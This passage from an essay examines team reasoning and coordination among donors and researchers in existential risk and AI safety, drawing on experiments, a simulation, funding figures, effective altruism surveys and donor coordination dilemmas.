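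Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games in which players could match on any of three options, two of which they could not tell apart. Suppose matching on either of those two would pay each player 10, and matching on the third would pay 6. If both players aim for the indistinguishable options, they will match only half the time, for an average of 5 each, so the third option is best for the team. Faillo and colleagues found that players were more likely to reason this way when the third option paid them more equally than the other two, and less likely when matching on either of the other two would have paid both players more. A large group faces a similar difficulty when it could divide its work in several equally good ways and nothing singles one out.

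Thom and colleagues found a link between identification and coordination in games of pure mutual interest, where nobody has to fear betrayal. Less fear of betrayal therefore cannot explain the link, but expectations still might, since a player who feels close to her partner might also think she can predict the partner's choice. In Thom and colleagues' laboratory comparison, however, strangers played a team reasoning strategy more often than friends did, so anonymity need not prevent people from reasoning as a team.

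### Giving to a worldwide pool

*Global social identity and global cooperation* (Buchan, Brewer and colleagues, 2011) best separates identification from expectations in a large group. The researchers recruited members of the general population in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran to play a multilevel public goods game, in which people can contribute to shared pools at different scales. Participants who identified more strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the global pool, even after the researchers accounted for what participants expected others to give.

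This finding suggests that identification is more than a belief that others will cooperate. But the study doesn't separate identification from altruism, because someone who says she identifies with humanity may care more about people in other countries without thinking of humanity as a single agent.

*Local Reasons to Give Globally* reports a similar result from two countries. In a regression on 173 people, each additional point of global identification was associated with a contribution 0.59 units higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 1.07). The analysis controlled for country, income and local identification, but not for expectations. Global identification and the three controls together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in giving.

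Global identification also tends to be weaker than local identification. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2018) found that people felt less attached to the world than to their nation or local community. But the two need not conflict. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023), which reports experiments in the same six countries, found that people who identified with all of humanity supported local and national goals at least as strongly as global ones.

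*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, December 2025) tests how people contribute when a smaller group competes with a larger one for the same contribution. The experiment analysed 171 online groups of six, each divided into two trios. In each of 20 rounds, every player received one coin to invest or keep. If at least four of the six invested in the global pool, all six received two coins each. In one version of the game, players could instead invest it in a pool for their own trio, which paid each member two coins if at least two invested. Another version kept the trio pools but raised the global reward to 2.5 coins.

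| Share of choices | Global pool only | Local pools added | Local pools and larger global reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested globally | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Invested locally | not available | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Kept the coin | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Adding the local pools changed which group people cooperated with, but did not significantly change how many cooperated. The six players met the global target in 71.4 per cent of rounds without local pools and in 43.2 per cent with them. A member of a large group may therefore need to know which collective effort the others will support, as well as that they are generous.

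Pilgrim and colleagues measured identification on a scale from 0 to 100 by asking players to drag a circle marked "Me" toward a circle for each group. Before the first round, players averaged about 90 for the group of six and slightly more for their own trio. Such high scores for strangers in invented towns suggest that the scale measures something easier to produce than a readiness to treat the group as one agent. Even so, for every ten points more that a player identified with the six than with her trio, the odds that she would invest globally rather than locally in the first round were about a third higher.

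Players also identified more with their group when it met its target. This fits Schwenkenbecher's suggestion that information about other members can strengthen a sense of membership. But players also learned from success that the others were willing to contribute, and the analysis of first-round choices did not control for what players expected, so the result does not separate identification from expectations.

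The groups were also very small, with six players and a target of four, so one person's coin often mattered. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the chance of being decisive in many global problems is "vanishingly small". Their results therefore cannot show whether identification would lead someone to contribute when their contribution matters as little as Shivani's.

### A simulation with 100 agents

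In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) used a computer model to study how team reasoners fare in a larger population. They placed 100 agents on a grid, where each played two-player games with its direct neighbours. Some agents were team reasoners who followed Bacharach's theory, and the rest followed standard game theory. The games were Hi-Lo, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, in which two hunters choose between stag and hare.

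A team reasoner cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its current value of ω was above about one third, and it settled on high in Hi-Lo when that value reached one half. The threshold for Stag Hunt was lower than for Hi-Lo. The agents did not know the true ω and could not directly observe how their neighbours reasoned. They could identify a team reasoner by its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other agents always defected, but not by a good result in Hi-Lo, because standard agents chose partly at random and could match by luck.

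The agents chose ω by trial and error. Each agent tried different values and used the resulting payoffs to estimate which worked best. It usually considered only the last 12 steps, so that it could adapt when conditions changed. It then either used the best value so far or tested another. An agent that had done badly by trusting its neighbours could therefore try trusting them again later.

This procedure may not find the true ω because, as Noichl and Marx say, agents can replace an accurate estimate with an inaccurate one that gives them a higher payoff. Their ω is thus partly set to benefit the agent, whereas Bacharach's is purely an estimate. The simulation shows when team reasoning benefits an agent, but it does not show when a person has good reason to expect others to reason the same way.

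Team reasoners did better relative to the standard agents as the share of Hi-Lo and Stag Hunt games rose, because they coordinated while the standard agents chose partly at random. They did worse as the share of Prisoner's Dilemmas rose, because the standard agents could exploit their cooperation. Adding team reasoners increased the total payoff and always helped the existing team reasoners. It also helped the standard agents, except when everyone played only Hi-Lo.

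In one run, 70 per cent of the agents were team reasoners and the games were half Hi-Lo and half Prisoner's Dilemma. Clusters of cooperating neighbours formed, and Noichl and Marx think such clusters can survive losing individual members because the rest keep confirming one another's expectations.

Only the team reasoners could learn from experience in this set-up, which gave them an unfair advantage over the standard agents. Noichl and Marx therefore ran the simulation again with individual reasoners who could also learn. The table shows what each type did when ω was high.

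| Game | Team reasoner | Standard agent | Individual reasoner who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | high | partly random | high |
| Stag Hunt | stag | partly random | stag |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | defect | defect |

The learners coordinated as well as the team reasoners and still exploited them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the team reasoners' advantage disappeared. However, as long as the mix of games included some Prisoner's Dilemmas, a larger share of team reasoners still raised the average payoff for everyone.

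Each game involved only two players, so no agent's effect was negligible, even in a population of 100. The model is better at representing uncertainty about how others reason than at representing the situation of a donor whose gift is one of many thousands.

### Whether team reasoning survives competition

Noichl and Marx kept the number of team reasoners fixed during each run. Evolutionary models instead let more successful ways of reasoning replace less successful ones, and have produced conflicting results. As Noichl and Marx report, Amadae and Lempert (2015) found that team reasoners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma did worse than other types and died out. In a slightly different setting, Newton (2017) found that team reasoning could be stable even in that game.

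A calculation, which is not taken from either model, shows how a change in the setting can reverse the outcome. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a share x of the players are team reasoners, who always cooperate, and the rest always defect. If players meet at random, a team reasoner earns 3x on average and a defector earns 4x + (1 − x) = 3x + 1. Defectors earn one point more whatever the value of x, so team reasoners die out.

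Now suppose that each player meets someone of the same type with probability r, and otherwise meets someone at random. The average payoffs become:

- Team reasoner: 3r + 3(1 − r)x
- Defector: 1 + 3(1 − r)x

Team reasoners do better when r is greater than one third, no matter how rare they are. To survive, they need to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

Noichl and Marx suggest that competition on relative payoffs will probably favour individual reasoners, who gain at the expense of team reasoners. But if a type only has to reach a minimum payoff to survive, team reasoners may do better, because they raise payoffs for the whole population.

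People who can recognize one another, or who deal repeatedly with the same partners, can raise r by choosing whom to work with. Team reasoners in an anonymous crowd can't do this because they have no way to find one another.

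## Whether donors and researchers identify with one group

Members of the existential risk community are less anonymous to one another than the world's affluent people are. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area (Cremer and Kemp 2024, *Democratising Risk*), and a few funders supply most of its money. Members who want to reason as a team therefore have some chance of finding one another. But the community contains several overlapping groups, and a donor who asks "What should we do?" could mean any of them by "we".

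### People and money

In September 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These totals come from estimates of staff numbers at about 115 organizations. They could be too low because they omit many Chinese groups and many academics who do relevant work under another name. They could also be too high because they include 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where perhaps a quarter of the work deals with the risks of very advanced AI.

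The funding platform Manifund lists the main AI safety funders, with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
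| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |

The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, though this may count some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports (*AI safety funder bulletin*). Its AI safety grants have grown quickly. In *Democratising Risk*, an earlier version of the same work, Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated that it had given $196 million in total for potential risks from AI by December 2021. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants.

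Staff at AI companies may soon become important donors too. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare charities hope for a share, and at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

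Kosonen's illustrative figures give a rough sense of how much each group could achieve. If benefits scale in proportion to spending, one year's giving would lower the probability of catastrophe by these amounts:

| Donor or group | Amount | Starting risk 0.1% | Starting risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shivani | $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 44,000 |
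| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 31,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All the listed funders | $1.85 billion | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

Whether a donor takes these chances into account depends on how small a chance the donor ignores. A donor who ignores anything below 1 in 10,000 would dismiss even the combined effort at the lower starting risk, but not at the higher one.

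### Humanity

The largest group a donor could have in mind is humanity. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord advises readers to consider existential risk from humanity's perspective. He proposes that humanity first reduce the risk to a low level, which he calls existential security, and then undertake a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp quote Ord's phrase "If we steer humanity to a place of safety" and ask who "we" are. They worry that a risk some people find acceptable will be unacceptable to others, who had no say.

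Humanity is a large enough group to make a difference, since people build the AI systems that Ord worries about and could stop building them. But few people treat humanity as a single agent. Even people who say they identify with the world may care about people in other countries without seeing humanity that way. Spending doesn't suggest a common plan for survival either. *About me and Manifund* estimates that spending on frontier AI in 2025 was about a thousand times that on AI safety.

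A donor can still identify with humanity on Bacharach's theory. S would then be all of humanity, and T the small minority who think of humanity as one agent. T's members would want the best outcome for everyone, which suits a cause that mostly benefits people who don't contribute to it. But the donor could count only on what T can achieve, and most of T's members would probably be people who already work on existential risk or donate to reduce it.

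### The existential risk and AI safety fields

The people who work on existential risk include specialists in pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, but much of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million to 89 organizations that year, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. A vaccine specialist and an AI specialist may both want humanity to survive but not depend on each other. If Bacharach is right that people start to think as "we" when they see that they depend on one another, people in AI safety are more likely to do so than people in the wider field, and AI safety has nearly as much money.

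Some AI safety researchers discuss their field as if its talent were a shared resource to allocate. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Braun (2026) wished that the typical researcher would choose more ambitious problems and praised people whose risky projects had failed. This makes sense for the field as a whole, since ten risky projects may be a good plan even if nine of the researchers end up with nothing to show for their work. Another participant, Buck, replied that research into the inner workings of AI models had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful.

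Braun and Buck were both judging a combination of many people's choices, which is part of team reasoning. But a team benefactor could make the same remarks. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether they choose their own projects by first working out what everyone should do.

Small donors have fewer occasions to think as "we" than people who work directly on a problem, who spend their days among colleagues who think the work is important. On *Effective giving*, a page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, one donor describes "earning to give" (taking a paid job in order to donate) as lonely and thinks anyone doing it is lucky to have even one team-mate.

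Other donors on the same page explain how they decide where to give. One has donated about $150,000 over a couple of years and now gives only to AI safety because they concluded that it probably does far more good per dollar than other causes. This donor is calculating expected value as an individual. Another warns that if too many donors insist on tax-deductible gifts, advocacy groups that don't qualify will struggle to raise money. This donor considers the whole pool of donations, but advises looking for good opportunities that others have left unfunded, as a benefactor would.

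### Effective altruism and its label

Whetstone, in *EA Survey Series 2018*, used three yes-or-no questions to separate people who accept only the ideas of effective altruism from people who also accept the name. Respondents said whether they had heard of effective altruism, whether they broadly subscribed to its basic ideas, and whether they could "however loosely, be described as 'an Effective Altruist'". Of those who accepted the description, 33% had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income, compared with 5% of those who accepted only the ideas.

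So the label is associated with a greater commitment to giving, but it may not be the cause. *EA Survey 2017 Series Qualitative Comments Summary* reports that some respondents in the previous year's survey supported the movement's principles but did not count themselves as part of the community because they had not donated to effective charities. Others did not count themselves as members because they disagreed with some of the movement's ideas.

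These surveys also cannot show how common the identity is. Nobody has a complete list of effective altruists to sample at random, so the organizers rely on volunteers. According to *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), the invitation sent through newsletters and social media addressed people who already thought of themselves, however loosely, as effective altruists.

The larger problem is that the question about the label isn't about how people make decisions. Someone could answer yes and still decide as an individual where every dollar goes, while the imagined researcher who rejects every label would answer no even though she identifies with a group. A more useful survey would ask people whether they chose their last gift or project by predicting what others would do and filling a gap, or by starting from a plan for everyone. It would also have to ask those who filled a gap why they did so,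 since that could be their part of a collective plan.

Public reputation makes the label even harder to interpret. Pollard reports that the movement suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main backers, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, though its ideas are regaining support in technology circles. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Trump White House has more recently criticized the movement sharply, and that Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to it. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, sorts the company's newly rich staff into open effective altruists, secret ones and people who are merely curious.

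An outsider can't easily tell a person who conceals the label from one who has abandoned it or never accepted it. People have motives for avoiding an unpopular label that are unrelated to how they reason. Public distancing could still weaken identification over time, if Hindriks is right that people identify with a group when a shared category stands out to them. Distancing also makes it harder for members to recognize one another.

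Effective altruism is the richest of these groups after humanity, but reducing existential risk is only one of its aims. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on 30 November that Coefficient Giving would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Of this, $1 billion is for 2026, the same amount that Manifund expects it to give to AI safety that year.

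Individual members are divided as well. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents rated AI risks and animal welfare higher, while less engaged respondents put more emphasis on climate change, global health and poverty. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the effective altruists in its sample as lukewarm about longtermism. One item in that survey asked whether longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus. Respondents have to consider what the group should do to answer it, so it is closer to team reasoning than a question about the label. The lukewarm response suggests that the group has not settled on an answer.

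If Shivani thinks of effective altruists as "we", the best combination of actions for that group might include many donors buying bednets. Her part could be to buy bednets too, even if she never discounts small probabilities.

### A circle of funders

A small circle of funders can know one another and agree on a plan. Lightcone Commons is a platform where funders see the same applications and evaluations and split the cost of projects that several of them like. Its guidance to each funder is to "fund what you value the most". Members commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time.

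These rules suit separate agents who want to deal fairly with one another. The platform's organizers say that a funder would usually prefer others to pay first, leaving it more money for whatever it alone cares about. A group with a single objective would not have this problem, because its members wouldn't care whose money paid for which project. Some of the platform's funders may still think of themselves as a team, but the platform doesn't require them to.

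Coefficient Giving is closer to a single agent in List and Pettit's sense, since it has staff, procedures and a budget. It could also match the billion dollars in Kosonen's example within a year. Shivani is not a member, though. She can add her $10,000 to a project it supports but has no part in its decisions.

### What the members want

Identification also requires a single objective, and "reducing existential risk" covers several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this includes a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people who want to prevent extinction would be content with that future. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma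 it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

Other members care most about preventing suffering on a vast scale (s-risk). Moss and Schmiess found that some respondents to a survey of effective altruists named it when asked for causes missing from the standard list. Preventing extinction can conflict with this aim, because a future with a great many people could also contain a great deal of suffering. A donor who cares most about suffering might accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid such a future, but a donor who puts human survival above almost everything else would not.

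Members also disagree about whether to build advanced AI at all. The estimate of 1,100 people includes both the staff of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are building advanced AI. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord for recommending research on how to make advanced AI safe but not measures to delay, stop or democratically control it. AI researchers in general are divided too. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

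Donors' financial interests complicate this dispute. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders such as Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies. Bacharach thought that a shared fate is one of the cues that lead people to identify with a group. But a halt could sharply reduce these donors' wealth, so campaigners may doubt that the donors would support one even if it were the best plan. Such doubts can make identification less likely, even if they are unfair.

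Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's best-known definitions hide these conflicts. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism (seeking the largest possible sum of well-being) and transhumanism (seeing value in moving beyond present human nature). Ord's definition sounds more neutral because it refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying that potential. But we cannot identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is, and Ord postpones that question until after humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp say *The Precipice* already assumes an answer when it counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe. They consider Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition easier to challenge because readers can see its values.

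Their argument is about influential books and papers, so it does not show how many donors accept the whole outlook, and they acknowledge that individual authors differ. But it points to a danger for team reasoning. In Gold and Sugden's open meeting, everyone could declare that the objective is to protect humanity's potential, and hear everyone else agree, while each had a different future in mind. They would seem to have common knowledge of a team objective when they did not share one.

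### A narrower aim

Cremer and Kemp suggest that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, whatever else they value. They recommend studying extinction risk separately from the question of which futures are good. A team could similarly take the probability of avoiding extinction as U.

This would help, but members would still care about things that U leaves out. One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is Bostrom's argument that preventing catastrophe might require extreme surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers.

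| Plan | Chance of extinction | Chance of lasting tyranny | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Worldwide surveillance | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Stricter laboratory rules | 4% | 2% | 6% |

If the team considers only extinction, surveillance is the best plan. But a member who thinks lasting tyranny is just as bad would rather do nothing than take part. The team could solve this by considering only plans that every member prefers to doing nothing, much as Sugden requires a team's objective to serve every member's advantage. It would then choose stricter laboratory rules and accept a higher risk of extinction than under surveillance.

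A narrower aim does less to settle disagreements about facts. Suppose two donors care only about avoiding extinction and both start from a risk of 5%. One thinks a halt to AI development would reduce the risk to 2% and careful development would reduce it to 4%. The other thinks careful development would reduce it to 3% and a halt only to 4%, because less careful developers would ignore the halt. They have the same U, but they don't have common knowledge of which combination of actions makes it highest, so they can't reach a conclusion by simple team reasoning. An organized group could vote or average its members' estimates. Averaging would favour the halt, with a risk of 3% compared with 3.5% for careful development, and the second donor would have to help with a plan she thinks is worse. Scattered donors have no such procedure unless they set one up.

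Someone who wants a halt and someone who wants careful development may still agree on particular projects, such as tests that show whether an AI system is dangerous, since one needs evidence for stopping and the other needs to know when to stop. Shivani could identify with the people who support such tests without joining them on anything else. That group would have a clearer objective than the whole field, but less money. If a tenth of the $1.85 billion went to projects that everyone accepts, the reduction in risk would fall from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 540,000 at the lower starting risk, and from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 11,000 at the higher one.

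## What assurance donors and researchers have of one another

Suppose Shivani decides that "we" means the people who support tests of whether an AI system is dangerous. She shares an aim with them but has met almost none of them. Before she treats her $10,000 as part of a joint effort, she might want to believe several things about the others:

- They will give money or work.
- They will do so because they ask what the whole group should do.
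- They agree with her about how to divide the work.

Published grants are evidence only that others will give. A donor who reads the funders' figures for 2025 can reasonably expect them to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety next year, whatever she does. But she can't tell from the figures whether a funder started from a plan for everyone or filled a gap it expected others to leave. Funding the same work doesn't prove that funders agree, either, since those who want a halt to AI development and those who don't can pay for the same tests.

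A team benefactor only needs to forecast what others will give, and she can do this fairly well because more than half of the expected money comes from Coefficient Giving. Under Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner also needs to estimate how many others identify with the group. Under Sugden's, she needs reason to believe that the others reason as a team and agree on the best plan. She has to base these beliefs on how people in the community say they decide.

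### Asking what difference "I" make

The effective altruism community's best-known question, "How can I make the biggest difference I can?", is in the singular. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defined effective altruism as asking this question and reasoning carefully from the evidence to answer it. *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (Dietz, 2019) quotes this definition and argues that it leaves something out, because people who all follow it perfectly can still do less good together than they could have done.

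In Dietz's example, two donors choose between a charity that gives cash to very poor people and a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions. Each gift of cash lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors fund the lobbying, it lifts millions out of poverty (2 million in the table). Otherwise it fails.

| People lifted out of poverty | Donor 2: lobbying | Donor 2: cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor 1: lobbying** | 2,000,000 | 1 |
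| **Donor 1: cash** | 1 | 2 |

If both give cash, each has done the most good she can, given what the other is doing. Neither has broken MacAskill's rule, yet they have missed the far better result.

When the payoffs differ this much, though, only some donors fall into the trap. If Donor 1 thinks that Donor 2 will pay for lobbying with probability p, lobbying has the higher expected value whenever p is greater than 1 in 2 million. A donor who maximizes expected value will therefore choose lobbying unless she is almost certain that the other donor won't. A donor who ignores tiny probabilities is more likely to fall into the trap. If she puts p below her threshold, she gives cash, and an equally doubtful partner does the same.

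Dietz was answering Brian Berkey, who had defended effective altruism against the charge that it neglects political and economic reform. Berkey argued that if a person's efforts would help bring about a reform, effective altruism already tells her to pursue it. If her efforts would be futile because too few others will join, he argued, it is unreasonable to ask her to spend money on the reform when that money could help someone elsewhere.

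Dietz accepts both points but still thinks that effective altruism's philosophy is incomplete. It says that each person should do the most good she can, and he thinks it should add that "we" should do the most good we can together. The two claims are compatible because, as Regan showed, when a group achieves its best possible outcome, no member could have done better by acting differently. But the added claim would change nothing in practice if donors kept deciding as individuals. Dietz therefore suggests that effective altruists could use team reasoning, and give to the lobbying group because that is their part of what effective altruists should do together.

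Dietz adds that such a donor might still refuse to do anything she knew would prevent her from doing the most good individually. This refusal makes the proposal easier for effective altruists to accept, but it brings back the need for assurance, since a donor who expects the other to give cash will give cash too. The same refusal would stop Shivani from doing her part if she discounts small probabilities, because by her individual standard the bednets do more good however many people give to AI safety.

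Dietz describes what effective altruists could do but offers only a little evidence of what they already do. At a conference in San Francisco in 2017, MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said that as the community grew, it had become more important to ask "How can we do the most good?" His urging suggests that many people in the community were not yet asking this.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

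Donors who reason separately may also hold back when they see a good opportunity. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can give her money to something else. Bob has the same incentive, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100,000 and their shared favourite charity needs exactly that much. Alice rates a fully funded favourite at 10 and her own second choice at 6, and she places no value on Bob's second choice. Bob's ratings mirror hers. If Bob pays for the favourite, Alice can fund her second choice and get 16. If she pays for the favourite and Bob doesn't, she gets 10. If each relies on the other and funds a second choice, the favourite gets nothing and each donor gets 6. *Philanthropic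 coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this outcome as a real danger when donors can give early to their second choices.

Donors who are honest about their plans can end up with less influence over a charity's total funding than if they had kept quiet. One donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift toward its own target, SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million. GiveWell settled on $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes, so that the donor would not regret having spoken.

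The usual remedy is to split the cost. If Alice and Bob each pay half of the favourite's budget and give the rest to their second choices, each gets 10 + 3 = 13. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought splitting was defensible because it lets a large funder coordinate with many small donors without talking to each of them.

Donors who split a charity's funding gap each year can still offset one another if the gap carries over from one year to the next, according to *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016). If a large funder always pays half of the gap, an extra dollar from another donor this year can shrink next year's gap by a dollar and the funder's next payment by 50 cents.

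*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects to the attitude behind splitting. Its author asks why a large funder should guard against small donors who have not yet taken advantage of it, and thinks the large funder's fair share would be more than 80% anyway. In *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, a funder explains that it paid in full for projects it thought were much better than its other options, but not for some closer cases, because it guessed that small donors would move their money to less useful things if it did. The funder was predicting how small donors would respond, as a benefactor would.

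These disputes mostly concern global health charities, but the organizers of Lightcone Commons see the same temptation among funders of AI safety. In a comment to GiveWell, Michelle Hutchinson suggested a solution: if Alice and Bob had similar values and trusted each other's judgement, one could fund the favourite and the other could fund whatever they together judged next best.

### Free riding without selfishness

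Donors can free ride on one another even when each of them gives away all their money. Scott Behmer has argued that the standard advice in effective altruism encourages this, because it steers people away from causes that many others already support. Two funders with $1,000 each are enough to illustrate the argument. One wants to do the most good for all people, present and future, and thinks a dollar for AI safety is worth 1.5 times as much as a dollar for fighting climate change. The other is an environmentalist who thinks a dollar for nature conservation is worth 1.5 times as much as one for fighting climate change. Neither values the other's favourite cause.

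If both funders pay for climate work, each sees $2,000 go to a cause they value. The table lists the results in thousands of dollars' worth of climate work, with the first funder's valuation first.

| | Environmentalist: climate | Environmentalist: conservation |
|---|---|---|
| **First funder: climate** | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| **First funder: AI safety** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, the first funder gains 0.5 by choosing AI safety, and the environmentalist gains 0.5 by choosing conservation. Each ends up with 1.5 when both could have had 2. If they reasoned as a team, they would fund climate work, and both would be better off by their own standards, as Sugden requires.

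Whether cooperation helps depends on how strongly each funder prefers their favourite cause to the shared one. If one funder valued a dollar for AI safety ten times as much as a dollar for climate work, the shared cause, and the environmentalist valued conservation ten times as much, acting separately would give each a value of 10, compared with 2 from cooperating. With two funders, cooperation helps only when each considers their favourite less than twice as good as the shared cause. With 20 similar funders, each with a different favourite, it helps when the favourite is less than 20 times as good.

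People who work on AI risk could face the same choice. A campaigner for a halt might rate protests slightly above safety tests, and someone who favours careful development might rate research at AI companies slightly above safety tests. If each funds only their first choice, the safety tests they both value get no money.

Drescher (2020), in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, gives a kinder reading of the advice to look for neglected causes. If people have similar values, they can divide up the work with little communication by going where few others have gone. Behmer imagines people with very different values, for whom the same habit means relying on others to fund what everyone wants. Drescher thinks neither picture is quite true. A donor who sees others filling gaps therefore cannot tell whether they are cooperating with her or free riding.

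### Advice to act as a community

Some organizations tell people to think beyond their individual effect. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours criticizes "single-player" thinking, in which a person looks for the best action while assuming that everyone else's choices stay fixed. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* concedes that effective altruism can easily encourage this habit, and that the organization's past advice to stay flexible steered people away from becoming the specialists the community needed.

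One common mistake is to turn down a job because someone else would take it. Suppose a job does 10 units of good and there is an 80% chance that Bob would do it equally well if Amy declined. On a simple calculation, Amy adds only 10 − 8 = 2 units by taking it. But if she takes the job, Bob is free to do something else. If his next best job does 7 units, the chance of freeing him adds 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which brings Amy's total to 7.6. If her own alternative is worth 5 units, she does more good by taking the job, though she would have declined it based on the simple calculation.

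Such worries affect real decisions. In May 2026, Drescher wrote about avoiding almost all jobs in effective altruism for 12 years, partly from fear of displacing a better candidate. Drescher now thinks applicants and employers should ideally work out hiring decisions together, because each has information the other lacks. This is one person's account, though another forum member replied that much of it was familiar.

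Amy can correct her mistake without thinking as "we", since she only needs to predict better what Bob will do. The "portfolio approach" that 80,000 Hours recommends is closer to team reasoning. A person views the community more like a single entity, lists its best opportunities and works out the ideal allocation of people among them. She then asks how she can best move the community toward that allocation, which involves considering how others will respond, whereas a team reasoner would simply do her part. Under this approach, someone with medical training might still work on pandemics even if she thinks that AI is the greater risk.

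80,000 Hours suggests that donors offer to pay a share of a charity's funding gap in proportion to their yearly giving, and says it recommends this to its key donors. It also suggests giving to anything clearly above an agreed standard until the gap closes. Both rules work best if everyone follows them, and a donor who adopts one for that reason is reasoning much as a team member would. But published advice shows what 80,000 Hours would like donors to do, so it is weaker evidence that many of them reason this way than a survey of their actual decisions would be.

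### When one member acts for everyone

Wanting to act for the group can cause harm if each person relies on her own judgement of what the group should do. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call one version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, quoted by 80,000 Hours, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but the least cautious one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which decides the matter for everybody.

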